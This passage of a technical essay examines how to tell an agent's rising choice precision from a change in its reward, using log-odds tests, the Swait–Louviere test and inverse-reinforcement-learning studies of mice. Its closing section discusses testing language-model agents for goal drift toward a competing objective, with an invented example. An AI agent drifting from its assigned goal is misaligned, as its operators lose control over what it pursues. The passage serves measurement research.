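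With only a few options, the condition on order is too weak. If the values are 2, 1.5 and 0 at one deadline and 2, 1.2 and 0 at another, every comparison of weights has the same result, although the ratio of A's advantages over the other two options has changed from 1:4 to 1:2.5. For such cases, the paper's appendix replaces that condition with an axiom called Log-odds Ratio Invariance, which requires the ratios of weights to be the same at every deadline. This is the rank-one condition with the bias removed. Preference Consistency then guarantees that the signs don't change.

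The habit doesn't make u harder to recover, and the choices also determine α up to an added constant. The exception is an agent whose choices never vary with the deadline. Its u is constant, and its λ could have any value.

A small example shows how to recover these quantities:

| | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with no deliberation | −1 | 0.5 |
| Log-odds with a short deadline | 1 | 1.5 |
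| Log-odds with a long deadline | 3 | 2.5 |
| Weight of evidence, short deadline | 2 | 1 |
| Weight of evidence, long deadline | 4 | 2 |

The log-odds are not in a fixed ratio, and the agent favours B with no deliberation or a short deadline but A with a long one. A test that ignored the bias would wrongly indicate a change in the reward. The weights of evidence for A and B stay in the ratio 2 to 1. If C's utility is set to 0 and A's to 1, B's utility is its weight divided by A's, or 0.5. The noise is 1 divided by A's weight, so it is 0.5 at the short deadline and 0.25 at the long one.

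Most observers don't have a record of choices at infinite temperature. They can subtract the log-odds at the earliest available time instead, which also removes the bias and leaves

(β_t − β_0)(u(a) − u(b)).

These differences still have rank one, but the subtraction removes a row, so the test requires data from at least three times and has (T − 2)(m − 1) conditions. The subtraction also leaves the starting value β_0 unknown, because any part of the utility at that time could be counted as habit.

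The subtraction removes every component that doesn't grow, whether or not it is a habit. Suppose an engineer keeps the temperature fixed and scales up a program's reward for speed, but forgets to scale its penalty for using fuel. In one-step choices, the log-odds pass the adjusted test, with the speed reward as u and the fuel penalty as α. But the whole reward has changed direction, because speed now counts for more relative to fuel. Passing the adjusted test therefore shows that one component grew along a fixed direction, but not whether the rest was habit or reward.

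### The Swait–Louviere test

Researchers in marketing and transport use a version of the rank-one test to compare two sets of choices. Unequal noise alone can make the coefficients differ, which is also the problem in Allison's comparison. To address this, Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, proposed a test of whether two data sets share the same tastes, the same scale, or both. Standard logit software can run the test.

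To run the test, the researcher first fits a separate model with K coefficients to each data set, which takes 2K parameters in total. They then fit a joint model with K + 1 parameters, in which both sets share the same coefficients but the second has its own relative scale, μ. If tastes are equal up to scale, twice the loss in log-likelihood from the separate models to the joint one follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, the same number as in a rank-one test with two rows and K columns. Ordinary software can fit the joint model by multiplying every attribute in the second data set by a trial value of μ, estimating a single logit on the combined data, and repeating this with other values to find the μ with the highest likelihood.

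If this step does not reject equal tastes, the researcher sets μ to 1 and refits the joint model. Twice the further drop in log-likelihood is the statistic for testing whether the scales are also equal, with one degree of freedom.

Here is the test applied to three invented records of 1,000 choices each, with the log-odds of A against B and against C as the two coefficients:

| Record | A | B | C | Test of equal tastes | Test of equal scale |
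|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 665 | 245 | 90 | | |
| Late, after cooling | 867 | 117 | 16 | under 0.1 | 130 |
| Late, after a change of direction | 721 | 266 | 13 | 29 | not applicable |

The threshold for either test is 3.84 at the 5 per cent level. For the cooled agent, the researcher does not reject equal tastes but does reject equal scale, with μ estimated at 2. For the agent with the new reward, the researcher rejects equal tastes. The test could easily miss this change in a small sample. With the same percentages but only 100 choices in each record, the statistic would be 2.9 instead of 29, and the researcher would not reject equal tastes.

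When tastes differ, there is no single measure of how much the scale changed. Suppose the products of β and value for options A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 in the early record, and 4, 3 and 0 in the changed one. The difference between A and B implies that β hasn't changed, but the difference between A and C implies that it has doubled, and the difference between B and C that it has tripled. For this reason, *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention*, a study of choices made by people in South Africa and Zimbabwe, stopped after the first step. Preferences differed between the countries (chi-squared = 44.47, p < 0.01), so the researchers could not test for a difference in scale and analysed each country separately.

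The method extends to more than two data sets. *Do labeled versus unlabeled treatments of alternatives' names influence stated choice outputs?* compares answers to several types of question about travel, and describes the usual approach of fixing the scale of one data set at 1 and estimating the others relative to it. If each day of an agent's record is a data set and the first day's scale is fixed at 1, the estimated scales give β_t divided by its value on the first day, provided that the reward stayed fixed.

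### When a fixed reward fails the test

A planner can fail even though its reward and habits never change, because cooling alters the entropy part of its values. Suppose an undiscounted agent first picks A, B or C and plans for a constant temperature. A leads to one option worth 2, B to eight options worth 1 each, and C to one option worth 0. The log-odds of its first choice are:

| β | A against B | A against C |
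|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.08 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 6 |

The ratio varies, and the preference between A and B reverses, as it did for the agent that could stop or continue. An observer who treated these as one-step choices would wrongly conclude that the reward had changed direction.

In this task, the test that allows for a habit gives the right answer. B's eight equal options act as a fixed bias of log 8. Subtracting the first row leaves (1, 2) and (2, 4), which are proportional.

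The correction fails when the later options have different values. If one of B's options is worth 1 and the other seven are worth 0, subtracting the first row leaves (1.61, 2) and (2.98, 4). The ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.74, because the agent spreads its choices over fewer of B's options as it cools. With enough data, the adjusted test would reject a fixed reward here too. The observer could avoid the error by fitting the planner's full model, or by testing only the last choice of each episode, which no later entropy affects.

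Pooling the records of several agents can also falsely suggest that what the reward favours has changed. Suppose two thirds of a population values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, while the rest values them at 0, 1 and 2. Everyone's β rises from 1 to 2, and nobody's reward changes. In the pooled choices, the log-odds of A over B rise from 0.66 to 1.60, but those of A over C rise only from 0.52 to 0.67. Because the two log-odds grow by different factors, the pooled choices fail the rank-one test, even though each person's choices pass it.

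*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) studies the same difficulty at a single point in time. Economists often test whether choice probabilities depend only on the options' positions on a single utility scale. They usually pool data across people, since few people make enough repeated choices to be tested individually. In one experiment on snacks, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58 per cent of the time. If a single scale explained these choices, people should have chosen KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84 per cent of the time, but they did so only 61 per cent of the time.

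One explanation is that KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare. But Si shows that the same figures could also come from a population in which everyone has a consistent ranking and never makes a mistake. In that population, 61 per cent rank KitKat above fruit snacks, and most of the others rank fruit snacks first, KitKat second and M&M's last.

Some patterns do distinguish between the explanations. If A beats B 90 per cent of the time, B beats C 90 per cent of the time, and A beats C only 60 per cent of the time, Si proves that no mixture of people who each follow a single scale could produce the result, although one person who finds A and C hard to compare could. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, a mixture of people can explain the cycle but difficult comparisons can't. Si also supplies a statistical test that allows for sampling error, and applies it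 to two experiments, one on snacks and one on judging the similarity of images. In both, differences between people explained the deviations well without any differences in difficulty.

Comparison difficulty could also distort the test's results over time. If an agent gradually learns to compare A with C, its log-odds for that pair will grow faster than the others, even though it values A and C as before.

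### When a new goal looks like noise

An observer who fixes the values in advance and fits only β can make the opposite error, mistaking a real change in what the reward favours for a change in randomness. The maximum-likelihood β is then the one at which the average value predicted by the model equals the average value of the actions the agent took. The observer values those actions by the old reward, so an agent that starts to pursue something else will appear to choose badly.

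Suppose an agent has β = 3 and values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. It then acquires a new goal, which changes the values to 1, 2 and 0 and leaves β at 3:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent before the change | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Agent after the change | 4.7% | 95.0% | 0.2% |
| Observer's fitted model after the change | 35.6% | 33.3% | 31.1% |

The agent is exactly as predictable as before, but the average value of its choices on the old scale has dropped from 1.95 to 1.04. The fitted β falls from 3 to 0.07 to match this drop, so the observer concludes that the agent has become almost random. Comparing the last two rows would reveal the mistake, because the fitted model predicts B a third of the time, while the agent chooses B nearly every time.

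A change in the reward's direction can also be mistaken for cooling. In the invented records above, the fitted rewards changed from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 3 and 0. An observer who assumed that they stayed at 2, 1 and 0 would report that β rose from 1 to 1.37.

The error is harder to detect when the new goal depends on something the observer doesn't record. Suppose a commuter values a fast route at 1 more than a slow one and has β = 3, so she takes the fast route on 95.3 per cent of mornings. She then starts driving a child to school, alternating daily between two schools. One is on the fast route and the other on the slow one, and taking the route that passes that day's school is worth an extra 2. She now takes the fast route 99.99 per cent of the time when that day's school is on it and 4.7 per cent of the time when it isn't.

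Over both kinds of day, she takes the fast route 52.4 per cent of the time, so the fitted β is 0.09. A navigation program that treated her choices as noise would keep recommending the fast route every morning. If the program recorded which school she was driving to, its data would show her preference reversing on half the days, which no temperature schedule could explain. Without that information, it records only two actions in what looks like a single state. She favours the fast route overall both before and after the change, so the proportions of fast and slow trips are compatible with the same preference and a higher temperature.

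## Telling the two apart in data from real agents

Researchers who study real agents rarely know the temperature or the reward. Many use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. Several recent methods let the inferred reward change over time but keep the temperature fixed, so if only an agent's temperature fell, they would infer that its reward had changed.

### Every record fits some changing reward

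Cao and colleagues prove that a changing reward can explain any behaviour at a fixed temperature, provided the agent gives every action some probability. Take any policy π_t, which may differ at every step, and any function v_t(s) that has the right value at the end of the task. The reward

r_t(s,a) = (1/β) log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γE[v_{t+1}(s′)]

makes π_t the best policy for a planner with inverse temperature β and entropy in its objective. It also makes v_t the planner's soft value, and no other reward does both.

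The first term is the log-probability reward that reproduces any record at a constant temperature. The other two terms together form a shaping reward with potential −v_t, so they change the soft values but not the policy.

A task with 25 states, 5 actions and 50 steps has 6,250 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities provide only 5,000 independent numbers, so the observer can choose the other 1,250 rewards freely, one for each state at each step. A model whose reward can change without restriction will therefore fit a cooled agent perfectly, so the good fit is not evidence that the agent's objective changed. The same is true for any other β or schedule of β.

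A fixed reward, by contrast, can fail to fit the data. Cao and colleagues study a planner with a known last step, whose policy may change as the end approaches even if its reward and temperature don't. With two steps left, for example, it has no reason to set out for distant water. They show when a record of the planner's policy over time determines a fixed reward up to an added constant. The observer must know the temperature, the discount factor and any reward paid at the end. The agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and different sequences of actions must lead it to divide its time differently among the states. If actions have no random effects and the agent can stay put at the start, the record needs to cover only one more step than it takes to reach the farthest state. In a five-by-five grid with the start in a corner, that is nine steps.

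If no fixed reward fits such a record, either the reward or the temperature changed, or the planning model is wrong. Even this test is unavailable in the A/B tree, because the agent never visits the same state at two steps. A fixed reward at constant temperature can reproduce any behavior there, including that of a cooling agent.

### Goals with changing weights

Since an unrestricted reward fits everything, any conclusion depends on the restrictions a researcher adds. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that an animal has a few goals whose importance changes gradually. Each goal has a map u_k(s), which gives the reward for being in each place, and a weight α_{k,t}:

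r_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} u_k(s).

The weights follow a random walk with small steps, which keeps them from changing abruptly. For 127 places and 20 time steps, two maps and their weights require 294 parameters, compared with 2,540 for a separate reward at every place and time. In the published equations, the values at time t use the reward at time t for all later steps, so the modelled animal always plans as if its current goals will last.

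Suppose this method is fitted to an agent that has a fixed reward and a β that rises from 1 to 3, and that always expects its current temperature to last. The method can reproduce the agent's behavior exactly with one map whose weight rises from 1 to 3. If the fixed reward combines two maps, both weights triple. Ashwood and colleagues state that their model needs no temperature parameter, because larger weights make the policy less random. A rising weight can therefore mean stronger motivation or less noise, and only a change in the ratio of the weights is evidence of a change in what the animal wants.

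Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to mice that Rosenberg and colleagues had recorded in a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and end points. Ten mice were thirsty and could find water at one end point. Another ten were not thirsty and had no water port. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select similar trajectories, 200 from the first group and 207 from the second, and fitted the model to 80 per cent of them.

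Two maps were enough for each group. The thirsty mice had a "water" map and a "home" map. The weight on the water map started high and then fell, and after about six seconds home was the more rewarding place. The other mice had a home map and an "explore" map, which rewarded many places in the labyrinth but not home.

No temperature schedule can explain the thirsty mice's crossover, because changing the temperature preserves the order of a fixed reward's values. The reward direction changed as the model measures it, but the animal's objective may not have. The model records only the mouse's location, not whether it has just drunk. A fixed reward for drinking when thirsty could therefore produce the same crossover, just as the unrecorded school run made a commuter's preferences seem to change.

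The model predicted the held-out trajectories much better than two fixed-reward methods, but neither of those methods let the temperature change. A fairer comparison would have used a model with a fixed reward and a free β_t. The difference in fit between that model and the one with changing weights would have measured the evidence that the weights changed direction.

### Goals that switch

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe et al., 2023) assumes that an animal switches abruptly between a few reward functions, called intentions. The probability of the next intention depends only on the present one. The method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), alternates between estimating which intention was active at each step and re-estimating the reward for each intention. The modelled animal chooses by softmax with β = 1 over ordinary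 optimal values, which include no entropy term.

Each intention in HIQL has its own reward for every action in every state, so it can reproduce any softmax policy. HIQL therefore treats a policy that differs only in being more random as a separate intention. If an agent's β jumps from 1 to 3 while its reward stays fixed, HIQL can fit the change with two intentions whose rewards are in the ratio 1 to 3. If β rises gradually, two intentions have to approximate the whole range, and the estimated probability of the second rises over time. In the month of choices between A and B, HIQL might find a "distracted" intention that picks A about three quarters of the time and a "focused" one that picks A 95 per cent of the time.

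Something close to this arises in one of the paper's own experiments. Nine mice chose between two water spouts, only one of which gave water, and the experimenters moved the water to the other spout once a mouse was doing well. A statistical criterion supported either two or three intentions, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because they found the result easier to interpret biologically:

| Intention | After a reward | After an error | Correct choices |
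|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | usually stays | usually switches | 86% |
| Disengaged | tends to stay | chooses about evenly | 64% |
| Exploration | usually switches | usually switches | 56% |

The three intentions look like three temperatures if we consider only the last column. If an observer recorded only correct choices, the fitted β would fall to 32 per cent of its exploitation level for the disengaged mice and to 13 per cent for the exploring ones.

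The middle columns rule this out. With ordinary optimal values, a change in temperature multiplies the log-odds by the same factor in every state. A temperature high enough to remove a mouse's preference after errors would also remove its preference after rewards, which the disengaged mice kept. A temperature that rises only after errors could explain their behavior, so the label "disengaged" may describe noise as much as motivation. The exploring mice reversed their preference after a reward, which no positive temperature can cause.

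Zhu and colleagues also fitted HIQL to the labyrinth trajectories, and it predicted held-out choices better than Ashwood and colleagues' method. They concluded that abrupt switches describe natural decisions better than smooth changes do. The comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because the methods also compute values differently and only one lets rewards depend on actions. In a simulated grid, HIQL's basic algorithm did better even when both methods used a single unchanging reward. The labyrinth results give the conclusion some separate support, because adding intentions improved HIQL's predictions considerably, while adding maps hardly improved the smooth method's predictions.

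In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the switching model by letting the chance of a switch depend on where the animal is and the reward depend on where it has just been. Their method, SWIRL, has modes, states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor, but no temperature that changes over time. They fitted it to 238 labyrinth trajectories of 500 steps each from the thirsty mice and found three modes, which they called water, home and explore.

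In this experiment, the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, and the inferred rewards reflect that. In the explore mode, the inferred reward for a mouse already at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, while the reward for arriving from elsewhere was 0.7. The model therefore treats some behavior as a fixed response to what the mouse has just done, where a simpler model would infer a change of goal.

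A model can predict behaviour well without recovering the true reward. Ke and colleagues showed this in a simulation, where they gave an artificial agent a water reward that depended on its previous position and then fitted four versions of their model. All four predicted held-out behaviour better than a model with a single fixed reward, but only the version that included both kinds of dependence recovered the true rewards accurately.

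If an agent's β jumped between 1 and 3, SWIRL could find two modes with proportional rewards. Ke and colleagues rescale each reward map to run from 0 to 1 for display, so two modes that differed only in temperature would have identical maps.

SWIRL was also applied to 159 recordings of mice in an empty arena. Another program had already divided the mice's behaviour into types such as sniffing and grooming. SWIRL found five modes, and the two that became more common later in the recordings mostly rewarded pausing. In two of the other modes, the inferred rewards had correlations of 0.40 and 0.48 with measured dopamine. The dopamine measurements provide evidence beyond the mice's choices, but tripling every reward would leave the correlations unchanged, so they can support the inferred direction of the reward but not its scale.

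### The fewest switches or the fewest features

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from Cao and colleagues' theorem. Many changing rewards fit any given policy, so they look for the simplest, defined as either the one that changes least often or the one built from the fewest features. They fix the weight on entropy at 1, which is the same as fixing β at 1. Their agent foresees how its rewards will change, unlike the animals in the other models.

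To minimise switches, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. It finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, then the longest stretch before that, and so on. This is safe because whether one reward can explain a stretch doesn't depend on the soft values assumed for the steps after it. If those values are wrong by d(s) at the switch, adding the shaping term d(s) − γE[d(s′)] to the reward throughout the preceding stretch corrects the error at every step.

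Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated agents in a five-by-five grid. Each agent acted for 50 steps, and its reward changed five times. They measured how well the inferred stretches matched the true ones on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give:

| Data | Agreement | Switches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action probabilities | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 trajectories | 1.00 | 5.0 |
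| 2,000,000 trajectories | 0.88 | 4.1 |
| 800,000 trajectories | 0.67 | 3.0 |
| 200,000 trajectories | 0.39 | 1.1 |

The labyrinth studies had only a few hundred trajectories each, which was enough because their models assumed much more about how rewards change. The table also shows that a small sample biases this method towards a constant reward, because the method selects the simplest explanation consistent with the uncertainty.

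If an agent's β jumps once from 1 to 3 while its reward u stays fixed, the algorithm needs at most one switch, at the time of the jump. The reward can be 3u after the switch, but before it the matching reward is u plus a shaping term, because the modelled agent expects its rewards to triple, whereas the real agent expected only its temperature to fall. Suppose the real agent foresaw the jump and didn't discount, and that at the jump its soft value was 2 in state X and 0 in state Y. The shaping term then subtracts 4 from the reward for moving from Y to X and adds 4 for moving back. This term disappears at the switch, so the agent appears to have disliked X and then changed its mind.

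If β rises at every step and the choices are one-step, the first method finds a switch at every step. The second method, which minimises the number of features, handles this case better because it finds one feature with a growing weight, as Ashwood and colleagues' model would. When actions affect later states, the shaping terms usually add further features, so cooling again looks like a change of goals.

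### Agents that are still learning

An agent's behaviour can also change because it is learning to pursue a fixed reward. Ashwood and colleagues left out roughly the first 25 trajectories for each mouse and noted that they were not studying learning. Ke and colleagues kept the whole night of data but assumed that the mice acted optimally, since most of the learning seemed to happen in the first hour.

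Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, use the learning period as data. They assume that the agent follows REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. After each step, the policy's parameters θ change by

αγ^t R ∇ log π(a|s),

where α is the learning rate, R is the reward, and the gradient ∇ log π shows how to change θ to make the chosen action more likely. An observer who knows how the parameters changed can solve for R.

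The parameters are hidden, so the method estimates them from behaviour. It groups consecutive trajectories into bundles, trains a network to imitate the agent in each bundle, and treats the differences between successive networks as the agent's learning steps. In a seven-by-seven grid, Sivakumar and colleagues used 333 bundles of 15 trajectories. A new agent trained on the inferred reward earned an average of 57.8, and the original averaged 57.5. The rough shape of the reward was visible after the first 750 of 5,000 episodes.

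This method has its own unidentified scale. The learning rate and the reward enter the update only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the update unchanged. Sivakumar and colleagues assume the observer knows the learning rate, which sets the scale, as fixing β does in the other methods.

The method would infer the wrong rewards from an agent that had finished learning and was only cooling. If β rises slightly from 1 in the agent with values of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the log-odds of A against C grow twice as fast as those of A against B. If REINFORCE had caused this change in an agent with one adjustable parameter per action, the average update for each action would have been its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeded the average. The updates for A and C are equal and opposite, but the agent picks A 66.5 per cent of the time and C 9 per cent. The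 inferred gap in reward between B and C is therefore 7.4 times the gap between A and B, although the true gaps are equal.

The same calculation gives a way to tell learning from cooling. If this agent were learning from rewards of 2, 1 and 0, its log-odds of A against B and of A against C would at first grow at almost the same rate, 0.423 and 0.424 times the learning rate. The rank-one test would reject cooling with a fixed reward, but an observer who didn't consider learning could wrongly conclude that the agent's goals had changed.

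### Information that breaks the tie

The most direct remedy is to know the temperature. If an experimenter sets β_t or reads it from a program, dividing the log-odds of one-step choices by β_t gives the reward differences at each time. These differences grow if the reward factor grows, but not if the agent only cools. For a planner, knowing the temperature still leaves v_t undetermined, so the observer can't tell whether an action gives a high reward now or leads to a good state.

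Cao and colleagues show that observing the agent under a second discount factor or in a second environment can remove that freedom, provided the agent has the same reward and the same known temperature in both cases. Comparing the two policies gives one equation for each action in each state, with two unknown values per state. For example, 10 states and 4 actions give 40 equations in 20 unknowns. If the agent's actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways, the solution determines the reward up to an added constant. If the two cases are too similar, small errors in the estimated probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

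For example, suppose an undiscounted agent with β = 1 has log-odds of 2 for choosing X over Y in a long game. The experimenter then announces that the game will end after the next move, which reduces the discount factor to zero, and the log-odds drop to 0.5. The immediate reward for X is therefore 0.5 higher than for Y, and the other 1.5 of the original log-odds came from what the agent expected afterwards.

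This comparison doesn't reveal the temperature. If β is unknown but the same in both situations, the solution gives β times the reward. If a planner foresees its temperature schedule and the observer knows the discount factor, the option-deletion test can distinguish cooling from growing rewards.

Researchers can also use a new environment to check a fitted reward. The shaping terms that let a fixed-temperature model imitate a cooling planner depend on where actions lead, so they can give wrong predictions after the layout changes. Shehab and colleagues tested their fewest-features method this way, although with agents whose rewards did change. They inferred rewards in an open grid and used them to predict behaviour in a grid with barriers. The average log-likelihood was −1.252, close to the −1.250 that the true rewards gave. Ashwood and colleagues' method scored −1.355, and a method with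 a fixed reward scored −1.324.

Direct access to the action probabilities removes sampling error, which matters most for rare actions. Shehab and colleagues bound the error in an estimated log-probability. For 1,000 observations at their 99.99 per cent confidence level, the bound is about 0.16 for an action with probability one half and about 2.4 for one with probability one tenth. Even exact probabilities do not separate the scale of the reward from β.

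### AI agents

The operator of a language model can often read its token probabilities and usually sets its sampling temperature, which removes two of the difficulties in studying mice. If the sampling temperature stayed at 1 throughout a task, it can't explain a change in the agent's behaviour. But the model's own probabilities may still have become more or less concentrated because of further training or a change in the text it is working from.

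Training can sharpen a model's choices at a fixed sampling temperature, but the operator can vary the temperature to check what kind of change occurred. Suppose further training moves the log-odds of one token against two others, measured at temperature 1, from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4. Sampling the new model at temperature 2 restores the old relative probabilities of these three tokens. If a single temperature does this for every token in every context, training changed only how concentrated the model's choices are; otherwise, it also changed the relative strength of the model's preferences.

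Pure sharpening could still come from either a smaller entropy bonus or larger rewards during training. We can't tell which from the finished model's choices, though the engineers' records may show it.

The same distinction matters in tests of goal drift, a gradual departure from the objective an agent was given. Suppose a test offers an agent three actions at the start and end of a long task. One serves the assigned goal, one serves a competing goal, and one is pointless:

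| | Assigned goal | Competing goal | Pointless action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the task | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| End, if the agent has become more random | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| End, if the competing goal has gained value | 66.5% | 32.3% | 1.2% |

If a test counts only how often the agent serves the assigned goal, both endings get the same score, and a rise in temperature could explain either. The pointless action distinguishes them, because the agent chooses it more often only if it has become more random.

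The test requires a fixed sampling temperature, and the value chosen also matters. At zero, the model always picks its most probable token. If each action is a single token, the agent in all three rows would choose the assigned goal every time, and the test would detect no change until the competing goal became more probable. At 1, the frequencies reflect the model's own probabilities, which the operator can read directly if the software provides them.

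When an action takes several tokens to write, lowering the sampling temperature can change the odds between whole actions by different factors, as it did with "tap" and "close". Comparing two runs at different temperatures could then make it look as though the agent's goals had changed when they had not. The operator can avoid this by computing each whole action's probability at a temperature of 1, at both the start and the end of the task, and applying the rank-one test to those probabilities.
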